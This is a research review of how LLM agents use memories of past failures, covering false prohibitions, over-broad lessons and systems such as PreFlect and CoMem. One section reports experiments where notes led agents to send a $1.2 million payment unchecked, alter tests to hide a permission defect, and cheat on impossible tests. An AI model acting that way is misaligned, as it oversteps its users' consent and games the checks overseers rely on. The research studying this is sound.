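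Allard and colleagues found a similar problem when they selected notes by comparing numerical representations of the task descriptions. This method found tasks using the same tools, such as other calendar tasks, but not necessarily tasks with the same kind of error. It reached 53.3 percent overall, compared with 56.1 percent when GPT-5.2 also read the lessons. A model that reads the note could in principle recognise that cancelling a booking resembles deleting a file.

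ERL still selects its notes only once, before the agent starts. If a user asks the agent to free up space without mentioning shared files, the danger may become apparent only when the agent finds one. AutoGuide, an earlier system, searches for advice at every step. This is slower, and it finds no advice when the current situation matches none of those stored. On Gaia2, AutoGuide did well on search tasks (61.9 percent) but worse than ReAct on execution tasks (39.6 percent).

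ExpeL avoids the problem for its rules by including all of them every time, but this becomes impractical as the list grows. When Allard and colleagues chose notes at random, performance peaked at around 40 to 60 notes and then declined. The best random selection scored 53.8 percent overall and did slightly better than GPT-5.2's choices on search tasks (63.1 against 60.7 percent). Careful selection did raise the success rate on execution tasks, from 44.4 to 51.4 percent.

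Tasks that combine familiar parts in new ways are another difficulty. ERL slightly improved results in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, but lowered them for a telecom company, from 30.0 to 28.3 percent. Allard and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The telecom tasks combine smaller problems in many ways, so a stored note is less likely to fit the whole task, and customers who operate their own devices are unpredictable.

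Poor retrieval can make a lesson look narrower than it is. Suppose a warning raises the chance of avoiding a mistake from 30 to 80 percent when the agent reads it, but the agent retrieves it in only one of five relevant situations. The average avoidance rate will then be 40 percent, a gain of 10 points instead of 50. An experimenter can check for this by putting the warning directly into the prompt. If the agent now asks before cancelling the booking, it could already apply the lesson but hadn't retrieved it.

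## Lessons that are false or applied too widely

A warning can come up in the right situation and still do harm because it is wrong. Suppose the office agent deletes its own temporary files and, in the same job, sends a report to the wrong address. It loses ten points, and the administrator gives no reason. In its reflection, the agent blames the loss on deleting the files. It then stops deleting such files, so it never learns that deleting them carries no penalty.

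A false permission tends to correct itself. If the agent has wrongly noted that shared files are safe to delete, it will keep deleting them, and an administrator who notices one deletion in five will catch it after five deletions on average. A false prohibition produces no evidence against itself, because an agent that wrongly concludes that an approach always fails will never try it again. Du's survey describes this as a central risk of reflective memory. The young offenders in the Pathways study lowered their estimates of the risk when they offended and escaped arrest, but an agent that always obeys its own prohibition never has that experience.

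### Reflections about the wrong object

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for false reflections in existing Reflexion logs of GPT-3.5 attempting 134 ALFWorld tasks up to 15 times each. They use the term memory confabulation for a false account that an agent stores and keeps acting on across trials, even though it receives the correct task description at every reset.

To find such cases, they measured how often the agent repeated itself:

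$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$$

Here $M$ is the set of reflections $r_0, r_1, \dots$ on one task, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two texts are in wording. The reflection repetition rate (RRR) is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and two nearly copy earlier ones, the rate is 2/4, or 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen if its rate is 0.5 or higher.

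Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memories. Those 16 tasks took 7.6 trials on average, while the others took 1.5. Across all 50, the rank correlation between the repetition rate and the number of trials was 0.808. Some of this correlation comes from how the repetition rate is measured, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection has had no chance to repeat itself.

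None of the 121 reflections on the 16 frozen tasks named the correct object. In environment 22, for example, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. After failing the first trial, it wrote a reflection about a tomato and a microwave. It then received the correct task again, with that reflection in its context, and failed again. All 14 of its reflections were about the tomato and the microwave. The first one would soon have dropped out of Reflexion's short memory, but the agent kept repeating its content in new ones.

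A result as extreme as zero out of 121 may be due to mismatched task numbers. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of the game file and compared it with the text of the reflection. If the logs and the files numbered the tasks differently, the reflections could accurately describe other tasks.

Their reruns give some reason to suspect this. They ran the 16 tasks again with the same model and no memory, and 14 remained unsolved after ten trials. They conclude that these 14 are too hard for the model. But by their own count of trials, the original agent had solved ten of the 14 within ten trials, with the supposedly false reflections in its context. The paper also lists all 16 as originally unsolved, which contradicts that count. Comparing the task descriptions in the logs with the file names would settle this.

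The other two tasks are the best evidence that the memory did harm. In both, the agent had to examine an object under a lamp. With its reflections, it needed seven trials on one task and eight on the other, but without them it needed only one trial on each. If the reruns did use the same tasks, false reflections kept the agent from doing something it could already do, although two tasks are a very small sample.

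As a remedy, Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that goes through the trajectory and lists every action to which the game replied "Nothing happens", along with any action the agent kept repeating. The agent bases its reflection on this list. In environment 35, where the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, the agent spent its first three trials following a search route from a different room layout. Once the list showed which action had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and solved the task. It had failed the same task without a memory and with a more structured reflection prompt.

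With this method, 86 percent of the reflections named the correct object, as expected from a prompt that contained the task description and asked for exact object names. But removing false statements from a memory does not give the agent an ability it lacks. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, compared with two when it had no memory. GPT-4o-mini also solved only two, although it named the correct object in every reflection.

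The type of feedback may affect how often reflections freeze. In the WebShop logs, 55 of 67 memories were frozen, compared with 4 of 23 in HumanEval. Dixit and colleagues note that WebShop shows only whether a purchase succeeded, while a programming test identifies the case that failed. Their explanation is plausible, although the two tasks differ in many other ways. It would also apply to an administrator who deducts ten points without giving a reason.

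### How a deleted rule can return

Deleting a false rule from the memory may not be enough to get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction. With the office agent, it could work like this:

1. The memory contains the false rule that deleting temporary files costs points.
2. The agent reads the rule, leaves the temporary files alone and compresses some videos instead. The job succeeds.
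3. The program stores the trajectory and its outcome.
4. A model later searches the stored trajectories for lessons. It finds a successful job in which the agent didn't touch the temporary files, and writes a new rule: compress videos and leave temporary files alone.

Deleting the original rule at this point does not change the stored trajectory or the new rule. The agent has also produced a record of success that appears to support its mistake.

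The evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules in practice is only observational. Wang and colleagues recorded which rules were in the agent's context during each trial, and flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings, rules derived from trials with a flagged rule in the context were more likely to be flagged than rules derived from other trials. The largest gap was 55 percentage points.

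Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. If the agent keeps retrieving certain rules for one difficult type of task, those rules and their successors will look harmful even if they are correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a causal effect, and they don't have the group sizes needed to judge the gap.

They also measured the immediate effect of false rules. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs that an agent does through simulated apps. It succeeded on 23 percent without rules, 40 percent with correct rules and 20 percent with false ones. It therefore completed about one task fewer with false rules than without rules, and about five more with correct rules. The experiment didn't test whether the false rules would reappear in new lessons.

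### Keeping the record and discarding the rule

Anti-Persistence, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, permanently stores only trajectories and their outcomes. Before each task, the agent can write new guidance from the records of similar tasks, and it discards the guidance afterwards. It chooses among four modes:

- None: it reads the old records directly.
- Imitation: it extracts patterns of action from successful trials.
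- Strategic: it derives a plan from successful trials.
- Corrective: it writes warnings based on up to five failed trials, with one successful trial for contrast if there is one.

The program scores each mode $\mu$ for the current task $\tau$ and picks the highest:

$$\hat r(\mu \mid \tau) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

The first term is the mode's average reward on similar past tasks, minus a small penalty for writing guidance. The second term is a bonus for modes with few trials. $N$ is the number of similar tasks consulted, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used the mode, and $c$ is 0.5. With ten similar tasks, a mode used in two of them gets a bonus of 0.54, while one used in eight gets 0.27. A mode that failed once therefore gets another chance. The bonus directly addresses the problem of avoidance that never gets tested, but only for the choice of mode, and nothing similar encourages the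 agent to retry an action it has learned to avoid.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the corrective mode with an invented task of heating an egg. In the records of similar tasks, one agent tried to heat a tomato it wasn't holding, another put a potato on the table before heating it, and a third searched cupboards for a microwave that was in plain sight. The model turns these failures into three prohibitions, each with a reason, such as not heating an object unless the agent is holding it. Because the prohibitions are written for the egg task, the agent doesn't have to work out whether an old rule about tomatoes applies.

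The agents trained for ten rounds of 50 tasks each. Wang and colleagues then froze each agent's memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. "Llama" is Llama-4-Scout, "Qwen" is Qwen3-Coder-Next and "Gemma" is Gemma-4-31B-it. ALF, Web and Sci stand for ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld.

| Method | Llama ALF | Llama Web | Llama Sci | Qwen ALF | Qwen Web | Qwen Sci | Gemma ALF | Gemma Web | Gemma Sci |
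|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 29.3 | 33.3 | 9.4 | 70.4 | 36.0 | 27.2 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 |
| Reflexion | 46.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 | 87.3 | 47.3 | 33.9 | 98.0 | 50.0 | 44.5 |
| ExpeL | 7.2 | 38.0 | 5.0 | 88.0 | 47.3 | 32.8 | 96.7 | 38.6 | 51.3 |
| AutoRefine (rules, with regular pruning) | 36.3 | 37.3 | 15.3 | 83.7 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 88.0 | 48.0 | 43.3 |
| Trajectories only | 41.6 | 45.3 | 20.0 | 84.4 | 50.7 | 43.8 | 96.0 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
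| Rules only | 42.7 | 37.3 | 18.9 | 84.7 | 38.3 | 34.0 | 92.7 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| Trajectories and rules | 33.3 | 35.3 | 7.2 | 81.9 | 47.0 | 36.3 | 95.3 | 51.3 | 56.3 |
| Anti-Persistence | 54.7 | 46.3 | 30.6 | 96.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 97.3 | 53.3 | 54.1 |

Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine settings and averaged 59.9 percent. Storing trajectories alone averaged 53.5 percent, and adding stored rules lowered the average to 49.3 percent.

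ExpeL's results show how much the effect of a memory depends on the model. On ALFWorld, ExpeL raised Qwen's success rate from 70.4 to 88.0 percent but lowered Llama's from 29.3 to 7.2 percent. Llama may have written worse rules, or it may have handled the longer prompt badly. Results from ScienceWorld suggest the second problem, since Llama made an average of 5.25 model calls per task with trajectories alone but only 1.15 with trajectories and rules. It apparently gave up almost immediately, which could have happened even if the rules were correct.

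Reflexion beat ReAct in all nine settings, which is better than one would expect from its poor performance in BenchTrace. But the agent was tested on new tasks rather than retries. Wang and colleagues describe no adaptation of Reflexion for this purpose, only the procedure common to all methods, in which the memory grows during training and stays fixed during the test. If the agent read its critiques of other tasks, the gains are evidence of transfer, but it is hard to tell what transferred without knowing how it selected those critiques.

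A more direct test of discarding rules compared a version of Anti-Persistence that discarded its guidance with one that kept it for later tasks. Keeping the guidance lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7 to 26.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 46.3 to 34.0 percent on WebShop. Qwen's rates fell less, from 96.0 to 92.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 54.0 to 47.3 percent on WebShop.

False rules are probably not the only reason for this drop. In another WebShop experiment, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule before it entered the memory, which raised the success rate of an agent that stored only rules from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Either the review missed many false rules, or correct rules also lower the success rate when an agent reads them during tasks they don't fit.

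It is unclear how much the warnings contributed. The agents used the corrective mode for 14 to 29 percent of tasks, depending on the setting. Some of this use was forced, because the program rotated through the modes in the first three rounds and then chose at random a tenth of the time. When Qwen had to use one mode throughout, plans worked best on ALFWorld and imitation worked best on WebShop. Wang and colleagues didn't test the agents with only the other three modes, which would have shown whether warnings add anything.

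### Harmless lessons in the wrong place

A correct lesson can do damage outside the situation it came from. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless experiences and then tested them on tasks where the resulting lessons didn't apply. Most of the experiments used five Claude models.

In one experiment, a user asked the agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. It then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where looking at the details would reveal a reason to check with the user. One note by Claude Sonnet 4.6 began "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With this note, the agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten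 attempts. Without it, the agent raised the problem every time.

In a second experiment, the agent first repaired ten outdated software tests. The code was correct and the agent couldn't edit it, so changing the tests was the right solution. In the next situation, the test was correct and the code contained a defect, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agent should have left the test alone and reported the defect.

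The table gives the percentage of unsafe actions in everyday non-coding tasks and the percentage of cases where the agent changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect. The agent had no memory, the transcript of the earlier sessions, or its own note.

| Model | Unsafe: no memory | Unsafe: transcript | Unsafe: note | Defect hidden: no memory | Defect hidden: transcript | Defect hidden: note |
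|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

The newer models were less prone to unsafe actions, but this trend didn't hold everywhere. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes about repairing tests raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 percent and Sonnet 4.6's by only 4 points. Fable 5 barely changed. (Its low figures for hidden defects are partly due to a safety filter that ended many of its sessions.)

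The experiment closest to a remembered penalty used messages from people who had suffered because of uncritical feedback. One user, for instance, had failed an exam after others let their errors pass. The agent noted that this user wanted strict criticism. The note was meant to keep agents from overlooking errors, but they also applied it to arguments that had none. When reviewing 40 sound arguments, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60 percent of them, up from about 1 percent without the note. Sonnet 5 did so in 64.5 percent.

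These results show that a short note about a coding chore can change how an agent handles payments and medical visits, so the narrow transfer in many earlier experiments is not a general limit of these models. It probably helped that the program always loaded the note, so retrieval couldn't fail, and that "don't ask" is easier to apply to a new task than a lesson about how a particular tool works. None of these lessons came from the agent's own failures or from sanctions, so the results don't show how widely an agent would apply a lesson from a penalty it remembered.

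### Checking a lesson against its source

An agent may be able to find a mistake in a lesson itself if it can see where the lesson came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, a memory system that links each lesson to a summary of the trial it came from and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons in its context and has instructions to open the sources if a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed trial.

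Lee and colleagues first collected 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had solved in all three trials without one. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the causes.

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson | 70 |
| It followed a valid lesson outside its scope | 41 |
| It misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| It followed one lesson and missed a better one | 28 |
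| No visible link to the memory | 171 |

Wrong lessons were the most common single cause involving the memory, but valid lessons that were used out of scope or misused were together more common. One of ExpeL's wrong rules was that an ALFWorld lamp task ends once the object is next to a lit lamp, which is contradicted by the trajectory the rule came from.

Across eight sets of tasks, an agent using WikiTrace, which provides lessons with their sources, scored an average of 90.2. An agent with the same lessons but no sources scored 87.0, and one without a memory scored 79.5. Lee and colleagues also measured how often a memory turned a success into a failure. Access to the sources reduced this rate from 6.5 to 4.5 percent. Rerunning the agent without a memory turned 9.7 percent of its successes into failures by chance alone.

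Part of the improvement may come from the instructions to check rather than from the sources. WikiTrace also did better in trials where the agent never opened a source, and the agent reported using fewer lessons in those trials. The instructions could make an agent more selective simply by indicating that its lessons may be wrong.

Lessons from failures were more useful but riskier. In a Minecraft crafting game and in ScienceWorld, agents did better with lessons from failed trials alone than from successful trials alone. But without access to the sources, lessons from failures broke the most tasks, 9.3 percent in the crafting game and 9.4 percent in ScienceWorld. Access to the sources lowered these figures to 7.1 and 8.9 percent.

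In one case from the crafting game, a lesson from a failed trial wrongly prohibited a procedure that another lesson recommended. Avoiding the procedure can preserve a false prohibition like this. One agent opened the records, saw that the procedure had worked in a successful trial, and used it. Another agent with the same lessons but no access to the records followed the prohibition and failed.

This remedy needed a trial in which an agent had used the forbidden procedure. Lee and colleagues had one because they collected all their records from agents without a memory, which had no prohibition to obey. An agent that adds to its records while following its own rules might never produce such a trial. Lee and colleagues also caution that a link lets the agent check a lesson but doesn't verify it. The trajectory in which the office agent lost ten points shows both the deleted temporary files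 and the misdirected report, so rereading it wouldn't reveal which one the administrator objected to.

### Stating where a lesson applies

Another remedy is to record each failure together with the conditions under which it occurred. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also returns the agent to an earlier point in its task after a mistake. The system turns a failure into a general statement about the environment only if several attempts support it. Yu and colleagues warn that an agent that generalises too much from one local failure may rule out options that would work. Their system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points, but that figure includes the benefit of restoring the earlier state.

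Under this policy, the office agent would write the note "lost ten points in a job where I deleted temporary files and sent a report to the wrong address", but would not yet write a prohibition. If it later lost points for another misdirected report without having deleted anything, it would have evidence for the correct rule. But the agent may have to incur a penalty twice before it learns from it, so the policy is a poor one if the penalty is large or the damage is permanent.

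Liang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of sets of situations. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original experience $H$ justifies a lesson, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the note $m$ covers as written. The note is too broad if

$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

meaning that it covers at least one situation the experience doesn't justify. A careful writer can prevent this. But an agent can also read a correctly limited note and apply it beyond its limits, and better wording may not stop that.

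The experiments produced both false lessons and lessons applied too widely. Of 599 notes about permission, 93 percent were broader than what the user had said. But even notes that a judge rated as relatively narrow led to unsafe actions in 79 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for the broadest. Transcripts, which preserve the exact scope of the original permission, also raised the rate of unsafe actions, though usually by less than notes did. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15 percent of its permission notes, compared with 69 to 94 percent for the Claude models, but its notes still made it more likely to act unsafely.

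Stating the scope therefore seems to help, but not enough. Liang and colleagues suggest that a note should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and that the agent's program should ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. They haven't tested either proposal. The second looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on the agent reading its notes correctly.

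### Breadth and accuracy

An agent that stops doing anything after one penalty would pass the first-offence test as easily as the repeat test, without having predicted anything. A measure of foresight has to count the harmless acts it avoids as well as the punishable ones:

$$P(\text{holds back} \mid \text{act brings a penalty}) - P(\text{holds back} \mid \text{act is harmless})$$

The agent that does nothing scores $1 - 1 = 0$. An agent that holds back from 80 percent of the punishable acts and 10 percent of the harmless ones scores $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$.

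The same calculation shows why the notes about strict feedback did not improve judgement. If Opus 4.7 had found the flaw in 80 percent of bad arguments without its note and in all of them with it, a test that used only bad arguments would show a gain of 20 points. But with the note, it also wrongly criticised 60 percent of sound arguments, up from 1 percent, so the difference between the two rates would have fallen from 79 points to 40.

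Correcting a prohibition that is too broad requires evidence about the harmless acts it covers. After a task failure, the agent can get this evidence by occasionally trying the avoided action again, which usually risks only one more failed trial. After a sanction, trying again may lose points or harm someone. The office agent can avoid that risk by asking the administrator whether it may delete its temporary files. This works only while the agent still asks, and in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, a single note about a minor chore was often enough to stop the asking.

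## PreFlect and CoMem: using old failures to predict new ones

Most of the systems described so far give an agent its old lessons and leave it to work out which ones matter. An agent can also use its past failures to predict explicitly how a new job is likely to go wrong. The office agent could do this before it touches any file, then change its plan. Two systems from 2026, PreFlect and CoMem, work roughly like this. They are the strongest evidence so far that records of failure can help an agent foresee problems.

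### A backup for every action

The idea of reflecting before acting is older. In *Devil's Advocate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 agent carry out tasks on websites. Before each action, the agent had to complete the sentence "If your answer above is not correct, instead, the next action should be:". It still carried out its first choice, but it kept the alternatives and went back to try one if the result didn't fit the plan. In one example, the agent had to find the colour of a picture frame from an old order. It opened one order, found no frame, and returned to the list to open the order it had kept as an alternative.

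On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, this agent succeeded on 23.5 percent after seven rounds. A similar search method without the extra question reached 22.7 percent, and an agent that revised its plan only after a failure reached 19.8 percent. The clearest benefit was that the agent needed fewer new plans, 0.64 per task compared with 1.16 and 2.03 for the other two.

A backup plan doesn't prevent the first mistake. If an office agent deletes the budget sheet first and keeps "ask the owner" as its backup, it has already lost ten points by the time it asks. The agent also stored no failures from other tasks, so its alternatives came from GPT-4's general knowledge and the current task. It didn't make full use of failures on the same task either. When it had to write a refund request in a form with a single message box, its revised plan still put the order number, the reason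 and the amount into separate fields, which didn't exist.

### How PreFlect collects its errors

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) moved reflection earlier, to when the agent has a plan but hasn't acted on it. They based the reflection on recorded failures, which they collected in four steps.

1. Gathering: a GPT-4.1 agent attempted 100 questions three times each. Half came from HotpotQA and half from MuSiQue, a similar set of questions that require several facts. The researchers kept the 32 questions on which the agent had both succeeded and failed.
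2. Comparing: Gemini 3 Pro read the three trajectories for each question and looked for planning errors that explained the difference. This produced 68 diagnoses.
3. Merging: the model combined the diagnoses into four general types of error, with examples of failure and success.
4. Editing: the researchers deleted one type, poor search queries, because a plan rarely specifies individual queries.

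Three types remained. In *insufficient constraint verification*, the agent accepts an answer without checking every condition in the question. In *ineffective tool selection*, it persists with a tool that has failed or can't do the job. In *shallow content verification*, it relies on search snippets or summaries, or takes data from a page without checking that the data match the question.

One question was about an actor who had appeared in *Sleepy Hollow* and in the final six Harry Potter films. In one trial, the agent chose Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* and the Harry Potter series but not in all six of those films. In another, it checked this condition and chose Michael Gambon. The general error type describes the missing check and would apply equally to a question about a sports event or a company.

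### Checking a plan before acting on it

After the agent writes a plan, a separate reflector running on the same model receives the plan, the task, a list of the available tools and a summary of any work done so far. It compares the plan with the three error types and flags at most two critical errors. If it finds any, it rewrites the plan using the stored examples. The agent then starts work. If it gets stuck, it can request a new plan, which goes through the same check.

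The paper illustrates this with a question about a symbol on a website that no longer exists. After searching for 14 steps and finding nothing, the agent requested a new plan, which was to retrieve an image of the site's banner from an internet archive. The reflector classified this as ineffective tool selection because the agent's tools couldn't obtain the image that way. It revised the plan so that the agent would read the archived page's text instead, and the agent found the answer within three steps.

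The reflector predicted a failure that hadn't happened yet, but only after 14 unsuccessful steps. Its prompt also included the list of tools, so the prediction may have been based on that list rather than on the old failures.

### What the stored errors contribute

The researchers tested PreFlect on 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and on 100 factual questions from SimpleQA. None of the stored errors came from either set. In the table, the basic agent is Smolagents, an open-source agent framework, and Self-Refine has a model criticise and revise its own output. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

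| Agent | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 46.06 | 50.30 | 72 | 76 |
| With Reflexion | 49.70 | 52.73 | 79 | 78 |
| With Self-Refine | 49.70 | 50.91 | 78 | 81 |
| With PreFlect | 58.18 | 59.39 | 83 | 81 |

PreFlect clearly led on GAIA with both models, but on SimpleQA with Gemini it only tied with Self-Refine. All the stored failures came from GPT-4.1, so Gemini seems to have learned vicariously from another model's mistakes. The old and new tasks were moderately different. GAIA is broader than HotpotQA, but both involve searching the web with much the same tools.

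The most informative results come from versions of PreFlect with one part removed. The next table shows how many GAIA questions each version answered correctly with GPT-4.1, calculated from the published percentages. Level 3 is the hardest.

| Version | Level 1 (53) | Level 2 (86) | Level 3 (26) | All (165) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 30 | 41 | 5 | 76 (46.06%) |
| PreFlect without stored errors | 31 | 46 | 6 | 83 (50.30%) |
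| PreFlect without replanning | 29 | 47 | 9 | 85 (51.52%) |
| Complete PreFlect | 38 | 48 | 10 | 96 (58.18%) |

Without the stored errors, PreFlect lost 13 of the 20 questions it had gained, and without the replanning it lost 11. Wang, Cao and colleagues emphasise the fall on Level 3 from 38.46 to 23.08 percent, but that is a difference of four questions. Seven of the 13 lost questions were at the easiest level.

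The version of PreFlect without replanning is the best test of foresight, because it depends most on the check before the agent acts. It answered nine more questions than the basic agent and three more than the agent with Reflexion. Much of PreFlect's advantage therefore appears only when the agent can also revise its plan in response to what happens. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and even the nine-question difference could easily be partly due to chance.

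It's also unclear how accurate the predictions are. The reflector reported a critical error in 74.44 percent of the updated plans on GAIA, but nobody checked how many of those plans would have failed. The percentage alone doesn't measure accuracy, because a reflector that flagged every plan would also flag all the bad ones.

### How CoMem writes a prediction

PreFlect checks every plan against the same three errors. *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) describes a system that writes a new set of predictions for each task, based on individual past failures on similar tasks.

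1. Building the bank: the base model attempts each training task up to three times, with a reflection after each failure. The program ignores tasks that the model solves immediately. If a later attempt succeeds, the program stores the failed solution, the reflection and the repaired solution. If none does, it stores the last failed attempt and its reflection.
2. Retrieving a pair: for a given task, the program finds the five most similar repaired failures and the five most similar unrepaired ones. It draws one of each at random, favouring those that are most similar.
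3. Training: the base model reads each training task together with its pair and lists ways in which an attempt might go wrong. After discarding generic advice, the researchers use these lists to train a module, which is a copy of the base model with a small set of additional weights.
4. Predicting: for a new task, the program draws eight pairs, and the module writes a list of possible mistakes for each pair.

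The bank for maths, built with the model Qwen3-8B, contained 1,359 repaired and 1,374 unrepaired failures. On attempt $k$, the module $G_\phi$ and the agent's model $p_\theta$ work together as follows:

$$h^{(k)} \sim G_\phi(\cdot \mid x,\, R_x^{(k)})$$

$$y_k \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, r_{1:k-1},\, h^{(k)})$$

The module reads the task $x$ and a retrieved pair $R_x^{(k)}$, and writes a list of predicted mistakes $h^{(k)}$. The agent then produces its solution $y_k$ from the task, its reflections on earlier attempts $r_{1:k-1}$, and $h^{(k)}$. Without $h^{(k)}$, this second step would be the same as in Reflexion. On the first attempt there are no reflections yet, so the agent has only the task and the predicted mistakes.

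Shen and colleagues show the model an example of such a list. The new task is to find $f(-2)$ for $f(x) = 8x^3 - 6x^2 - 4x + 5$. The repaired failure concerns nested functions, where a solver must evaluate the inner function first. The unrepaired failure concerns the equation $f(f(x)) = 2$, where the solver overlooked some of the possible values. The list warns against substituting the wrong number, getting the sign of $(-2)^3$ wrong and leaving out a term. These warnings are sensible. The correct answer is $-64 - 24 + 8 + 5 = -75$, but a solver who thinks that $(-2)^3 = 8$ would get 53.

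But the list owes little to the two retrieved cases. Neither mentions negative powers, and a maths teacher could have written the same warnings after a glance at the problem. The prompt for maths even describes the retrieved cases as optional and asks the model to rely mainly on the current problem. (The prompt for programming tasks puts more emphasis on using them.)

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

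Two of the comparison systems share much of CoMem's design. DoT-Bank encourages more varied reflections than Reflexion and, if the agent still fails, shows it a solved example of a similar task. *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained module to DoT-Bank. On maths and programming tasks, this module also lists likely mistakes, but it reads only the task description, not recorded failures.

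The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs. For the last five sets, the researchers reused modules and banks from other data: MATH for the three maths sets, the programming set APPS for BigCodeBench-Hard, and MuSiQue for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Test set | One attempt, no memory | Reflexion | DoT-Bank | ParamMem | CoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.38 | 86.45 | 90.17 | 93.76 | 94.72 |
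| HumanEval+ | 81.19 | 84.87 | 88.14 | 93.66 | 95.09 |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.00 | 50.44 | 53.89 | 56.44 | 59.67 |
| HotpotQA | 82.4 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| MuSiQue | 43.1 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.67 | 33.33 | 33.33 | 42.22 | 44.44 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.56 | 26.67 | 30.00 | 31.11 | 36.67 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.11 | 62.50 | 65.28 | 71.11 | 73.06 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 26.35 | 39.86 | 45.50 | 45.50 | 50.23 |
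| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.8 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 96.1 |

CoMem's most impressive transfer is from its training problems in APPS, which are algorithmic puzzles, to BigCodeBench-Hard, which requires programs that combine functions from several software libraries. CoMem solved 50.23 percent of the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, compared with 39.86 percent for Reflexion.

Reflexion isn't the fairest comparison, though. When CoMem and DoT-Bank fail a task in the first round, they get a second round of attempts with a solved example, and Shen and colleagues describe no such round for Reflexion. CoMem led DoT-Bank and ParamMem by 4.7 points.

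Some of the other leads are very small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the gap between CoMem and ParamMem on AIME 2024 is less than one problem per run. CoMem came second to ParamMem on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B it also lost to ParamMem on MuSiQue, scoring 78.6 percent against 80.6 percent. Shen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's lists covered too few of the possible reasoning errors.

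### Did the warning work the first time?

According to Shen and colleagues, the predictions let an agent avoid an error it has not yet made. Only the first attempt can test this claim, because on later attempts the agent also has feedback and its own reflections. The paper doesn't report the agent's first-attempt success rate with a list of predicted mistakes. CoMem's scores count success within two rounds of up to five attempts each. On maths problems and factual questions, the program also stops as soon as an answer is correct, which is the kind of help that Huang and colleagues criticised in Reflexion.

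The nine case studies don't fill this gap, because in all of them CoMem's agent first produced a wrong answer or a faulty program and then repaired it. In one, it had to write a program that removes every value occurring more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The predicted mistakes included judging a value by its first occurrence. The agent's first program made this mistake and returned [1, 2, 3, 4]. In its reflection, the agent then recommended counting every value before removing any, and the next version worked.

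The paper doesn't state whether this warning was in the list for the first attempt. If it was, the agent made the mistake the module had predicted.

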